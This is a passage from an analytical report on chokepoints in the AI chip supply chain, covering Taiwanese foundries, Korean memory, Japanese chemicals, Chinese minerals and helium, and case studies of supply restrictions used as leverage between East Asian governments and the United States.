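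The study finds that 101 Japanese companies hold positions in 69 elements, about half the total. This surprisingly puts Japan second to the United States and just ahead of China, although Japanese policy documents name only three of the 69. In El Financiero's *La soberanía en materia de IA es una ilusión*, Liu and Turobov write that five key elements have only five suppliers, including South Korean companies. China has several positions in most or all of the 14 layers, and its policies cover more of the chain than most countries' do. The study locates advanced packaging mainly in Asian economies such as Taiwan, Vietnam and the Philippines, and policymakers elsewhere tend to ignore it.

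In these counts, Japan gets one position for an element whether ten Japanese companies supply it or a single company has 2% of the market. Every element also has equal weight, so being one of many suppliers of a common chemical counts as much as being the world's only maker of EUV machines. Japan's lead over China is therefore a lead in breadth. Liu and Turobov warn that neither kind of position proves government control, so the study mostly addresses the first test and leaves the other two open.

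Infobae also reports the team's view that countries like Japan have more influence over AI production than their own governments realise. The policy count is weak evidence for this. Japan began requiring export licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment in July 2023, and a state-backed fund bought the photoresist maker JSR in 2024, so some officials in Tokyo understand the country's position very well. A more likely explanation for the figure of three is that different offices write Japan's AI strategies and its chip policies, as separate documents. This separation could still cause trouble, since the officials who negotiate about AI may not have the list of chemicals in front of them.

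### The three tests, input by input

The table gives the latest shares for the main inputs. The replacement times are rough judgements of how long buyers would need to replace most of the lost supply, and would be shorter in a glut than in a shortage.

| Input | Main suppliers and share | Date of share | Time to replace | Governments that could close it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading-edge AI processors | TSMC, nearly all | 2025 | Two years or more | Taiwan, United States |
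| HBM | SK hynix and Samsung, about 80% | Mid-2025 | One to two years | South Korea, United States |
| Silicon wafers | Shin-Etsu and SUMCO, about 51% | Early 2020s | Months | Japan |
| Photoresist | Japanese companies, about 90% | Early 2020s | Six months to two years | Japan |
| Insulating film for packages | Ajinomoto, over 95% | 2026 | A year or more | Japan |
| Primary gallium | China, at least 90% | Early 2020s | One to three years | China |
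| Rare-earth magnets | China, about 94% | 2024 | Several years | China |
| EUV machines | ASML, all | 2026 | Ten years or more | Netherlands, United States |
| Design software and licensed circuit designs | American companies, 68% | 2025 | Several years | United States |

**Taiwan.** Stanford's 2026 index attributes nearly all cutting-edge AI chips to TSMC, as Taipei Times (2026) reports. Samsung and Intel also have advanced factories, but switching to either would take time. A customer would have to redo its chip layout, wait for usable yields on a very large chip and then find spare capacity. TSMC's Arizona plants shorten the wait for some customers.

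Taiwan's government can require licences for strategic exports and could stop shipments from the island. It has much less power over wafers that TSMC makes in Arizona, so each new American production line weakens Taiwan's position as the place where chips are made, but not its position as the home of TSMC's headquarters. The US government can already use the foreign direct product rule to stop factories in Taiwan from supplying Chinese buyers. Leading-edge foundry work therefore passes all three tests, and the two governments can cut off different customers.

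**South Korea.** SK hynix, Samsung and Micron make all the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM), according to the *Executive Summary* of The Machine Behind AI, an anonymous reference site. The site is a weak source for details but names the right companies. *Taiwan at the Core* (2026), published on a Taiwanese government website, describes South Korea as dominant. Estimates for mid-2025 gave SK hynix about 62% of the market, Micron 21% and Samsung 17%, for a Herfindahl-Hirschman concentration index of about 4,570. Samsung has since regained ground.

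A buyer cut off from the two Korean companies could not simply order more from Micron, the alternative supplier, because all three had allocated all their output through 2026. In a glut, Seoul would have much less leverage with the same market shares. The third test is also less clear than for Taiwan, because the Korean factories rely on American machines and Washington has restricted HBM sales to China since December 2024. Micron, though American, makes much of its HBM in Japan and Taiwan.

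Japan's shares of broad categories understate its importance. Evertiq's *Global semiconductor supply chain remains concentrated, exposing bottlenecks* (2025) gives it 26% of chipmaking equipment, behind the United States with 47%, and only 12% of materials, behind South Korea with 18%. But Japan makes some products within those categories that hardly anyone else does. Tokyo Electron, for example, has nearly the whole market for the machines that coat and develop wafers for EUV lithography. Shares of narrow categories can also mislead, since almost any supplier has a monopoly if the category is narrow enough, so a share is informative only if the category includes everything a buyer could switch to.

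Japan has a large share of the photoresist market, but the evidence is mixed on how hard its supply is to replace. When Japan restricted exports of three chip chemicals to South Korea in 2019, Korean companies found other suppliers at home and abroad, and Liu and Turobov conclude in El Financiero that chip production did not suffer. Ajinomoto's film would probably be harder to replace. Sherwood News' *What does delicious Asian food seasoning have to do with a potential* reports that the company is already struggling to expand fast enough, so any interruption would come when there is no spare supply.

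The Japanese government can block exports at most of these chokepoints by adding products to its export control list. Its equipment rules apply to every destination, with simpler licences for about 40 friendly countries and case-by-case decisions for China. The rules are weaker once a machine has left Japan, because Japanese law does little to restrict resale from one foreign country to another.

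**China.** Estimates of China's share of primary gallium range from 90% to 98%. The higher figure is from The Machine Behind AI's *Raw Materials*, which also puts China's share of germanium at about 60%. Both are by-products, gallium mostly of refining aluminium ore and germanium of zinc refining and coal. Other countries could recover more of both metals. Some used to, but stopped because Chinese metal was cheaper. New recovery lines would take perhaps one to three years.

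Gallium is also cheap to store in the amounts that buyers need. The United States uses about 20 tonnes a year, which would cost about $20 million at $1,000 a kilogram, but the stock has to be in place before a ban. China does well on the third test. *Mineral Demands for Resilient Semiconductor Supply Chains*, from the Washington think-tank CSIS, notes that the licences China introduced in 2023 let officials raise or lower the flow selectively, and that officials at first tended to approve applications. China can therefore supply Japan while refusing the United States, which makes licensing a more precise tool than a total ban.

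China's position is stronger in magnets. It mines about 60% of the rare earths used in magnets, refines about 91% and makes about 94% of the strongest magnets, so a new foreign mine alone solves little. Lynas, an Australian company, refines rare earths in Malaysia, but on a much smaller scale. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission warns in *Chained to China* (2025) that such dependence can take years to unwind. A cutoff would affect carmakers within weeks but AI more slowly, because the magnets go into chipmaking machines, hard disks and robots, and factories that already have their machines could keep working.

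The commission also expects Chinese production of "foundational" chips, the older and simpler ones that control power and machinery, to surge. The effect on factories elsewhere matters more than China's market share. If low prices drove foreign producers out, these chips, which have plenty of suppliers today, would start to fail the second test.

**The Netherlands and the United States.** ASML depends on German optics and American light sources, so the Netherlands, Germany and the United States could not keep making its machines without one another. Any of them could stop production, though, and the Dutch government has already refused to let EUV machines go to China. Liu and Turobov are therefore only half right when they argue that the three countries hold ASML's monopoly jointly and that none of them can exploit it alone.

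Design software is closer to a one-country chokepoint. Evertiq's 68% share for the United States includes licensed circuit designs as well as software. Some of the European Union's 25% is probably Siemens EDA, and Washington can restrict most of that company's business too. Customers can't stockpile software the way they stockpile metal, because licences expire and each new manufacturing process needs updated files. Washington stopped sales of design software to China for a few weeks in 2025.

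### Exposure, and what a stockpile buys

The second test becomes easier to apply with a formula for exposure, the output a buyer would lose between running out of stock and finding a substitute:

Exposure = (months to find a substitute − months of stock) × monthly output

A factory has no exposure to a supply cutoff if its stock lasts longer than it takes to replace the supplier. A hypothetical factory that processes 50,000 wafers a month, each worth $15,000, has a monthly output of $750 million. If it lost its only supplier of a chemical, it would need six months to test and certify another. If it had already approved a second supplier, it would need only three months for that supplier to increase production.

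| Stock | No second supplier ready | Second supplier already approved |
|---|---|---|
| None | $4.5 billion | $2.25 billion |
| 1.5 months | $3.4 billion | $1.1 billion |
| 3 months | $2.25 billion | 0 |
| 6 months | 0 | 0 |

An extra month of stock helps as much as cutting the search by a month. If the chemical costs $10 per wafer, as helium does, six months' supply costs $3 million and protects $4.5 billion of output. This is why Miller and Jackson favour reserves and pre-approved second suppliers to reduce China's leverage, and consider American self-sufficiency unrealistic. In *AI Supply Chains*, a talk at RIETI, a Japanese government research institute, Miller says that no country is close to self-sufficiency in chips.

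The formula also explains why threatening a ban can make it less effective. If a government announces a ban three months before it takes effect, buyers spend those months stockpiling. But some inputs are hard to stockpile. Photoresist deteriorates within months, and foundry capacity cannot be stored.

The result depends heavily on whose output is counted. At the defect rate used earlier, one wafer of very large accelerators yields about 29 good chips. At $30,000 each, they sell for about $870,000, nearly 60 times what the factory charges for the wafer. NVIDIA would therefore lose far more revenue in a stoppage than the factory would. Data centres would keep running on the accelerators they already have and lose only their planned growth. Some of the lost sales would come back later, so the figures are upper estimates of the final cost.

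### Helium and the Strait of Hormuz

In 2026, war in the Gulf stopped helium production in Qatar, which supplies about a third of the world's helium. No East Asian government had ordered the stoppage or could end it. Qatar separates helium from natural gas, so production stopped when its gas processing halted, and it ships the helium through the Strait of Hormuz. Chip factories use helium to cool wafers and find leaks, and in EUV machines.

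In April, RealClearWire's *America's AI Advantage Runs Into Trouble in the Strait of Hormuz* (2026), an opinion article, put the rise in helium spot prices at 40 to 100%. The war had also stranded roughly 200 of the containers that carry liquid helium. Chipmakers can store only about six weeks' supply before the liquid warms too much to use, so they couldn't protect themselves by stockpiling. In 2023, the American chip industry's trade association had warned of such a disruption.

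The danger was a physical shortage of helium rather than a higher price. Even if helium doubled from $10 to $20 a wafer, a $15,000 wafer would cost less than 0.1% more, so chipmakers could outbid most other users, including party-balloon sellers. The exposure formula gives a rough idea of the danger to the factory above if it needed six months to replace its Qatari gas.

- If the factory bought everything from Qatar, its stock would last 1.5 months and it would lose $3.4 billion of output.
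- If it bought two-thirds from Qatar, the stock would have to cover only the missing part and would last 2.25 months. For the other 3.75 months the factory would lose two-thirds of its output, about $1.9 billion.
- If it bought one-third from Qatar, the stock would last 4.5 months, and the loss would be about $375 million.

Going from one supplier to three equal ones cuts the loss by about 90%, without a bigger tank. The six months is a guess and could be too short, because helium produced in the United States is little help to a Korean factory without containers to ship it in. Kinaxis says new containers cost up to $1 million each and take up to 18 months to build.

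There is little evidence that chip production was damaged. Exports from South Korea and Taiwan kept booming, although soaring prices could have hidden a fall in volume. South Korea's industrial output did not fall, as it probably would have if the big chipmakers had stopped production for long. Most likely, the chipmakers paid more for helium, recycled more of it and bought supplies that would otherwise have gone to other users.

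Neon also ran short in 2022, when Russia invaded Ukraine, then a major supplier of the gas for lithography lasers. The Machine Behind AI reports that neon prices rose more than 500% in the second quarter, and that Intel, TSMC and others approved new suppliers. RealClearWire lists recycling, stockpiling and the shift to EUV as other remedies. EUV machines don't need the neon lasers but do use helium, the next gas to run short, so the shift increased the industry's need for it.

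Natural gas was potentially a bigger problem for Taiwan than helium. The island generates well over two-fifths of its electricity from imported gas, buys about a third of that gas from Qatar and stores only about 11 days' supply. If only the Qatari gas stopped arriving, those stocks would last about a month, which is enough time to bring in expensive replacement cargoes from Australia or elsewhere.

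Helium from the Gulf only partly meets the definition of a chokepoint. Its suppliers are few and replacing them is slow, but nobody could have offered Seoul or Taipei a private exemption in return for a concession. Qatar's government wanted to sell and could not, and Iran could threaten the ships but could not choose which chip factories went short. A blockade of Taiwan by Beijing would be similarly indiscriminate. The ships that bring in the island's gas use the same ports as much of the world's trade in chips and machinery, and China's own factories would also lose Taiwanese supplies.

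## When dependence becomes influence: the argument and its test cases

War caused the helium shortage, but in four cases since 2010 an East Asian government restricted the supply of a material, or seemed to, during an unrelated dispute with the buyer's government. These cases are the best evidence of when a strong position in the supply chain gives a government influence.

Influence is hard to measure because it covers only what another government would not otherwise have done. In *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade and the New Geoeconomics*, Debaere (2025) uses much the same test for geoeconomics, the study of how governments turn economic strength into power abroad.

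Influence is different from dependence, market power and prestige. Japan depends on China for yttrium, a metal used in heat-resistant coatings for jet engines and chipmaking tools, whether or not Beijing asks for anything in return. Market power lets SK hynix profit from high memory prices, but it gives Seoul no say over what the customers' governments do. Prestige, such as a high place in a ranking of AI models, may attract engineers and investors, but no government can threaten to withhold it.

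### Three accounts of trade and power

Albert Hirschman, an economist who had fled Nazi Germany, gave the classic account in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945). He distinguished two ways trade adds to a state's power. The supply effect is that imports make a country richer and better armed. The influence effect comes from the partner's fear of losing the trade. As the economist Barry Eichengreen explains, a dominant state can arrange its trade so that a disruption hurts the partner more than itself. Hirschman's main example was Germany in the 1930s, which bought heavily from south-eastern Europe. By 1938 more than half of Bulgaria's trade was with Germany, while Bulgaria accounted for only one or two per cent of Germany's. Hirschman devised an early version of the index that economists now apply to market shares to measure this concentration.

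In *Beyond asymmetry* (1978), Hirschman criticized his earlier theory for treating lopsided trade as if it would stay lopsided. A small country that depends on a large one thinks about its dependence constantly, while the large one has many other concerns, so the small one may work harder to escape than the large one does to keep it dependent.

To quantify the theory, Liu and Yang (2025) model in *International Power* how much pressure a country could exert by threatening to interrupt trade. They find that China has outsized power over its partners and that the United States has less than the size of its economy would suggest, according to Harvard Gazette's *When global trade is about more than money* (2025). They also find that countries build up this power when relations worsen, in anticipation of future disputes. Their measure captures potential power, so a country could score highly and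 still win nothing in an actual dispute.

In *Power and Interdependence* (1977), the political scientists Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye distinguished sensitivity from vulnerability. Sensitivity is how much a disruption harms a country before it changes its policies, and vulnerability is how much it still harms the country after it has adapted as best it can. A supplier gains much bargaining power only when its customer is vulnerable. South Korean chipmakers were sensitive to the loss of Qatari helium, because prices jumped at once, but they turned out not to be very vulnerable. Exposure, the output lost before a substitute arrives, is closer to vulnerability.

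Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponized Interdependence*, argue that global networks tend to make dependence unequal, because most traffic comes to pass through hubs. A state with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") or cut others off (the "chokepoint effect"). Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, describes the result as a bargaining advantage. Keohane and Nye had thought mostly about pairs of countries, and liberal scholars after them had expected global networks to make dependence roughly mutual.

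Farrell and Newman argue that a state also needs suitable institutions at home, and they illustrate this with two cases. With its allies, the United States could monitor the payment messages banks send each other and exclude a country's banks from the system. It could also monitor internet traffic, but it had no domestic institutions for ordering companies to cut off another state. China's mineral controls meet this condition better than they did in 2010, when Beijing had no general export control law and did not admit to restricting anything. Its law took effect in December 2020, and by February 2026 the control list covered around 1,100 items, according to Reuters' *China imposes export curbs on 20 Japanese firms over remilitarisation* (2026). Exporters must say who will use the goods and for what, so licensing also gives Beijing information.

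Minerals still don't fit easily into a theory about networks. A country that refines most of the world's gallium is a dominant seller, much as Germany was a dominant buyer in Hirschman's book. The American rule that applies to a Taiwanese foundry because of the machines it uses is much closer to what Farrell and Newman had in mind.

### The argument in five premises

Put together, these theories imply that a government can turn a supplier's position into influence if five things are true:

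1. The buyer cannot replace the input before its stocks run out.
2. The supplier's government controls the flow.
3. Stopping the flow hurts the supplier less than the buyer.
4. The buyer believes both the threat to stop and the promise to resume.
5. The concession costs the buyer less than the loss.

Buyers usually cope with shortages better than they expect, because they can use less as well as buy elsewhere. When rare-earth prices soared after 2010, Japanese glass companies recycled the cerium they used for polishing, and magnet makers found ways to use less dysprosium. Estimates of replacement time that include only the search for another seller are therefore too long.

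Some goods get past export controls. China banned antimony sales to the United States in December 2024, and over the next five months American imports of antimony oxides from Thailand and Mexico exceeded the total for nearly the previous three years. Much of that was probably Chinese antimony rerouted through those countries. A successful ban also makes evasion more profitable, because it raises the price abroad and lowers it at home.

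Comparing losses on the product alone is too narrow. Rare earths earn China very little, so halting exports seems to cost it almost nothing, but the buyer may retaliate with something else, and customers who leave may never come back. Hirschman's later point about attention also applies, because the supplier's loss comes late and falls on its exporters, so its government can easily underrate it.

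It is hard for a government to make a buyer believe both its threat to cut off supply and its promise that a concession will end the matter. Cutting off one customer makes the threat more credible to the next, but makes the promise less credible. The buyer will want to diversify whether or not it gives in.

As for the last premise, demands in these disputes are rarely about money. Once a threat is public, giving in also hurts a government politically at home, so the threat can make that government less willing to concede.

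The last two premises fit into one inequality. A buyer that cared only about money should concede if

C < (p − q) × L

where C is the cost of the concession, L the loss from a stoppage, p the chance of a stoppage if the buyer refuses, and q the chance of one even if it concedes. Takahide Kiuchi of Nomura Research Institute estimated in January 2026 that a three-month Chinese ban on rare earths would cost Japan 660 billion yen, about 0.11% of its GDP, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Japan urges China to drop controls on dual-use exports* (2026). If Tokyo put the chance of a ban at 90% without a concession and 10% with one, a concession would be worth up to 528 billion yen. If it thought Beijing would probably find another reason to restrict supplies, and put q at 60%, the figure would drop to 198 billion. The threat and the possible loss are the same in both cases.

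### China and Japan, 2010

On 7 September 2010 a Chinese trawler collided with Japanese coastguard ships near the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims as the Diaoyu. Japan arrested the captain. Beijing demanded his immediate release, suspended high-level contacts and detained four Japanese employees of a construction company. Around 21 September, traders began to report that Chinese customs officers were holding back rare earths bound for Japan. The Chinese government denied there was an embargo.

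Prosecutors in Okinawa released the captain on 24 September, the quickest apparent success of the four, but the release is weak evidence for the power of rare earths. Reports of a stoppage were only a few days old, nobody in Japan could yet have run short, and Tokyo was under several other kinds of pressure. Traders reported that normal shipments did not resume until November, about two months after the release. Beijing also demanded an apology and compensation but got neither.

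Even the stoppage is in some doubt. China had announced in July, before the collision, that it would cut its rare-earth export quotas for the year by about 40%, so supplies were tightening for everybody. The political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston later examined Japanese port records and did not find the across-the-board drop that a full embargo should have caused. There was probably some disruption at Chinese ports, given how many traders complained, but it may have been patchy.

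Estimates of the damage vary as much. Takeshi Higashifukasawa of Mizuho Research Institute puts it at about 0.9% of Japan's GDP, according to Reuters' *Corporate Japan’s rare-earth warnings get louder as China keeps the spigot closed*. That is eight times Kiuchi's figure for a three-month ban. Japan's economy grew by about 4% in the year of the stoppage. Higashifukasawa's estimate seems too high for a partial stoppage of roughly two months, unless it includes the wider price rise.

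### Japan and South Korea, 2019 to 2023

In late 2018 South Korea's Supreme Court ordered two Japanese companies, Nippon Steel and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, to compensate Koreans whom they had forced to work during the Second World War. Japan held that a 1965 treaty had settled all such claims and wanted Seoul to deal with the rulings itself. On 4 July 2019 the Japanese government began requiring a separate licence for each shipment to South Korea of three materials used in chips and displays: hydrogen fluoride, photoresist and fluorinated polyimide. In August it removed South Korea from its list of trusted destinations. Japanese officials cited poor export management in South Korea and denied that the measures were retaliation, though at first some had also mentioned the labour dispute.

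Japan exported no hydrogen fluoride to South Korea in August 2019, but it soon approved licences for photoresist, and later for the other two materials. Liu and Turobov's conclusion that Korean chip production did not suffer seems right. The companies had stocks, and Samsung could get photoresist from a Belgian plant, partly owned by Japan's JSR, that Tokyo's licences did not cover.

Seoul conceded nothing for more than three years. It complained to the World Trade Organization, paid companies to develop the materials at home and came close to ending an intelligence-sharing agreement with Japan, while Korean shoppers boycotted Japanese beer and clothes. In March 2023 a new president, Yoon Suk Yeol, announced that a South Korean foundation would compensate the victims with money from Korean companies. Ten days later Japan agreed to lift the controls on the three materials.

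Japan had got much of what it wanted, and Yoon's critics in Seoul called the plan a humiliation. But it is hard to credit the controls for Japan's success. Yoon had campaigned on better relations with Tokyo, mainly because of North Korea and the alliance with the United States, and by 2023 the materials were no longer scarce. The controls may have given him something to ask for in return, but they probably did not force him to make concessions.

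### China and the United States from December 2024

China imposed its controls on the United States in steps, each in response to a recent US action. On 3 December 2024, the day after the Biden administration restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking equipment, Beijing banned exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States. Beijing attached no public demand to the ban. Washington did not withdraw any chip controls because of it, and the antimony trade shifted to other routes.

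The measures of 2025 had far more effect. In April Beijing answered President Trump's tariffs by requiring licences to export seven rare earths, and magnets containing them, to any country. It issued them slowly, and within weeks carmakers ran out of magnets. Ford stopped a plant in Chicago for a week. In May the two governments suspended most of the new tariffs. When shipments were still slow, Washington blocked sales of design software and jet-engine parts to China. It lifted those limits in July, after Beijing began to approve more licences.

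In October China extended the controls to more rare earths and to foreign goods containing even small amounts of Chinese material, following the same logic as the American foreign direct product rule. Trump threatened an extra tariff of 100%. *Yttrium’s 125-Fold Price Gap Looms Over Trump-Xi Talks In Shenzhen* (Michael Kern, 2026) cites a later International Energy Agency estimate that full enforcement could put some $6.5 trillion a year of production outside China at risk. That figure counts the value of everything made with the materials, so the probable loss would be much smaller.

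Trump and Xi Jinping met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025. Trump halved a 20% tariff he had linked to fentanyl, bringing the overall rate on Chinese goods from 57% to 47%, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Chine : Washington met en garde ses entreprises contre des risques « accrus »* (2026). He also dropped the threatened 100% tariff and suspended for a year a new rule that extended American trade blacklists to the subsidiaries of listed companies. China suspended the October controls and the December 2024 ban, and promised general licences for buyers in the United States.

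This is the clearest case of influence among the four. Bloomberg's *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (The Straits Times, 2026) says the Chinese controls "helped pressure Washington to back down". "Helped" is fair, because falling financial markets and the prospect of empty shelves were also putting pressure on Trump. The concession was also easy for him to make. He had only recently imposed the tariffs he gave up, and he would have lost some of them anyway in February 2026, when the US Supreme Court struck down the tariffs that rested on emergency powers, including the one linked to fentanyl.

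The chip controls have been much harder to loosen. American officials suspended the blacklist rule but kept the limits on advanced processors and machines, and in November 2026, days before another summit, they added the rule on remote access. Beijing threatened countermeasures but extended its suspension of the mineral ban on 24 November. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the French bank Natixis, told Bloomberg, in an article carried by NDTV, that China should hold back because renewed rare-earth controls would wreck the truce. If she is right, cutting off supplies would also hurt China, and Beijing gains more by keeping that option in reserve.

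### The truce in December 2026

The word "truce" suggests that the minerals are flowing freely again, but only some of the controls are on hold.

| Chinese measure | What it covers | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024, first clause | Dual-use goods for US military users or purposes | In force |
| December 2024, second clause | Ban on gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials for the US; stricter checks on graphite | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
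| April 2025 | Licences for seven rare earths, including yttrium, to all countries | In force |
| October 2025 | More rare earths, some industrial diamonds, lithium battery technology | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |

Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026) sets out the second clause, under which China will not, in principle, permit such exports to the United States. With the clause suspended, an American buyer of gallium is again treated like buyers in most other countries and still needs a licence. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, a Washington think-tank, told VOA (2026) that China had suspended restrictions specific to the United States but had not eliminated its system of controls.

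The rest of the truce, including tariff relief on both sides, runs to 10 January. Trump and Xi agreed to the two-month extension in September, when they also agreed to discuss cutting tariffs on $30 billion of goods, according to The Straits Times' *China says US trade truce extension creates space to advance talks* (2026). By the end of the Shenzhen summit in November, they had not announced when those cuts would start. On 25 November, Washington said it planned a new 20% tariff on Chinese goods over excess manufacturing capacity. The two presidents are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December.

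Deliveries under the truce have been erratic. Reuters' *US, Japanese officials discussed China's yttrium curbs ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reports that China sent no yttrium to the United States in January, May or June 2026, and that the shortage stopped work in several industries. The White House had to ask Beijing to approve exports to one large American company that was losing hundreds of millions of dollars a month. Washington made its concessions in one afternoon, but a year later it is still requesting the minerals one licence at a time. This record affects whether buyers can believe a promise to resume exports.

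### China and Japan since January 2026

In November 2025 Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, told parliament that a Chinese invasion of Taiwan could be "a situation threatening Japan's survival", the legal condition for Japan to use force alongside an ally. Beijing wanted her to retract the statement. By the new year it had already tried cutting flights, warning its citizens against travelling to Japan or studying there, and stopping purchases of Japanese seafood (Liu 2026, *China bans certain rare earths and other exports to Japan*).

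On 6 January 2026 China's commerce ministry banned exports of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, to Japanese military users and for any use that could strengthen Japan's forces. The notice named no products. The consultancy Teneo thought the vagueness might be deliberate, since it worried Japanese companies immediately and left Beijing free to decide later how much to block. In February the ministry banned exports of these goods to 20 named organisations, including parts of Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, and put 20 more on a watch list. It did the same in June, as Liu, Ding and Xing (2026) report in *China includes 20 Japanese entities on watch list*, so each list now has 40 organisations.

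Chinese customs data show that the pressure is selective. According to Japan Today's *China has stalled Japan-bound exports of various critical minerals*, which draws on a Kyodo analysis, China sent Japan no dysprosium or terbium in the months after the January notice, and no molybdenum powder, which is used in missile parts. Exports of some gallium products stopped from January to April, while those of germanium and graphite hardly changed. Shipments of terbium and dysprosium oxide had stopped by November, two months before the formal ban, although Japan was still receiving large amounts of other rare earths in December.

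Yttrium is the best test of whether China is targeting Japan or is short of the metal. Japan received 18 tonnes from January to September 2026, compared with 887 a year earlier, while China's total yttrium exports fell by 26% to 934 tonnes, according to TG&VN's *Xuất khẩu đất hiếm của Trung Quốc sang Nhật Bản giảm 98%* (2026). Japan's share therefore fell from about 70% to 2%, while exports to all other countries more than doubled, which would not happen in a general shortage.

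A stoppage can also cost the seller very little. Kern quotes prices of $9,144 a tonne in China and about $1.15 million in Europe. At the Chinese price, the 869 tonnes that Japan lost were worth about $8 million, compared with the $4.2 billion that Kiuchi expected a three-month ban on all rare earths to cost. But a trader who smuggles one tonne out of China could make more than $1 million. In May the Chinese authorities detained two Japanese employees of the Fuji Electric group over an alleged attempt to take rare-earth products out of the country.

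The yttrium shortage may also hurt China indirectly. Japanese firms make yttrium-coated parts for American engine makers, and Washington has warned that the shortage could limit deliveries of jet engines to Comac, China's state aircraft manufacturer, according to Realtid's *Japan är nära att få slut på viktig metall*.

Accounts differ on how badly the controls have hurt Japan. In October the Financial Times reported that the country could run out of yttrium within months. Two days later the government's chief spokesman, Minoru Kihara, called this untrue. Nearly 200 Japanese company filings in May and June mentioned rare earths, and in more than two-thirds of them the company said export controls were harming its business or might do so. Two of these companies, the watchmaker Citizen and the medical-device maker Omron, told Reuters that the effect so far was nil or small. Companies make such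 disclosures to protect themselves against later complaints, so the filings are better evidence that companies are worried than that they have been harmed.

Takaichi has not retracted the remark. She won a landslide in February, a month after the ban, and promised to speed up Japan's military build-up. The ban may have helped her, though she was popular for other reasons too. Japan was on course to spend 2% of its GDP on defence, about eighteen times Kiuchi's estimate of the cost of a three-month ban, so even a government that believed the estimate could decide that the remark was worth the cost.

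Beijing describes its purpose differently. A foreign ministry spokeswoman said the controls were meant to prevent Japan's "remilitarization" and any attempt to get nuclear weapons, according to Global Times' *Rare-earth export controls on Japan aim to prevent 'remilitarization' nuclear ambitions* (2026). If that is the real aim, the policy can work without any concession from Japan. A missile maker without molybdenum powder makes fewer missiles, whatever the prime minister says. Denial works whenever a government controls the supply and the buyer can't find a substitute. American chip controls follow the same logic. But a government whose demands fail can always claim that denial was the goal. The near-total stop in yttrium shipments, which civilian factories also need, suggests that Beijing wants more than denial.

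### How often the supplier got its way

No supplier got everything it wanted in the four cases. China won a clear but partial victory over the United States on tariffs and the blacklist rule. Japan released the Chinese captain in 2010, but probably for reasons other than supply pressure. Japan got most of the settlement it wanted from South Korea, after nearly four years and a change of South Korean president. China has so far got nothing from Takaichi.

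The supplier had a large market share in all four disputes, so market share can't explain why the outcomes differed. What the supplier demanded explains more. Trump could reverse a tariff in a day and present it as a deal, but Seoul would have had to override its highest court, and Takaichi would have had to retract a statement about national security under open pressure from China. The size of the disruption also mattered. The rare-earth licences of 2025 stopped car factories, and Japan's chemical controls never came close to causing that much disruption.

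Four cases are too few to calculate a success rate, and the sample is skewed because a threat that works in private leaves no notice, customs data or newspaper story. Some governments have surely kept quiet about Taiwan or dropped a planned restriction because they feared losing their supply of magnets, but nobody can count those cases.

Every buyer looked for other suppliers afterwards, with mixed results. After 2010 a Japanese state agency and the trading company Sojitz put $250 million into Lynas, and Japan's dependence on Chinese rare earths fell from around 90% to around 60%. South Korea succeeded mostly with hydrogen fluoride, the only one of the chemicals involved that local firms already knew how to make. Japan's share of South Korea's hydrogen fluoride imports fell from about 42% in 2018 to about 8% in 2022. Its share of South Korea's photoresist imports fell only from 93% to 77%,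 and some of that drop was Japanese photoresist made in Belgium.

Japan's experience since January shows why such totals should be read with care. China still supplied 66% of Japan's rare-earth metal imports in 2025. Dünya's *Çin kritik metal sevkiyatını kıstı* (2026) points out that Japan kept depending on China for some heavy rare earths while it diversified, and the seven elements that Beijing put under licence in 2025 are all medium or heavy ones. Lynas will not start producing yttrium until 2028. Fifteen years of effort thus protected Japan against a repeat of 2010 but did little about the metals for which China was still almost the only supplier.

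American buyers have legal as well as commercial reasons to stop buying Chinese magnets. From 1 January 2027 US defence contractors may no longer use magnets made in China. *US-China-Handelsfrieden* (2026), an article on a German investor site, cites a trade journal in reporting that only 9.6% of China's magnet exports went to the United States in the first eight months of 2026, the lowest share on record. The figure doesn't distinguish buyers who left from buyers who were refused a licence. Beijing may also be making it riskier to leave. On 30 November three US departments and agencies warned American companies about six Chinese decrees issued since April, which they say expose firms to seizures, lawsuits and travel bans. China's commerce ministry denies that the rules single out any country.

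### Robots, from 29 December 2026

On the same day, China's commerce ministry announced export controls on a finished product, humanoid robots. From 29 December, exporters will need a licence for certain two-legged and wheeled models with military or dual uses. The rules set thresholds for weight, speed, range and the ability to jump or climb, and also cover some robotic joints and the software for legged robots, according to The Straits Times' *China curbs humanoid robot exports over security concerns* (2026).

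China has a larger market share in humanoid robots than in rare earths. Its companies shipped 97% of the world's humanoids in the first three quarters of 2026. But humanoids give China much less influence, because the buyers are mostly university researchers and other robot makers. Few factories use humanoids yet, so hardly anyone would have to stop work without them, and the United States had already restricted some foreign-made robots in July.

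The cost to China's own firms is easier to see. Shares in Unitree, one of the leading makers, fell by as much as 9.2% after the announcement. *Trump-Xi-Gipfel in Miami* (2026), from the same German site, puts foreign sales at more than 40% of the company's revenue. Joints may matter more than whole robots, since foreign companies that build their own robots buy parts from China. Jacob Feldgoise, an analyst at Georgetown University, sees the rules as part of a systematic effort to identify and control the technologies in which Chinese firms play a key role. According to the German article, which cites Reuters, restrictions on some AI and biotechnology products are expected to follow.

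## China's attempt to do without foreign chips

China can use minerals to put pressure on other countries because its firms dominate production. But it buys AI chips from abroad, and American officials decide which ones it may have. Beijing has tried for years to replace foreign chips with Chinese ones. How close it has come depends on whether "self-sufficiency" means that Chinese suppliers win most Chinese orders, that their products match the best foreign ones, or that they could keep producing if foreign supplies stopped.

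### Three meanings of self-sufficiency

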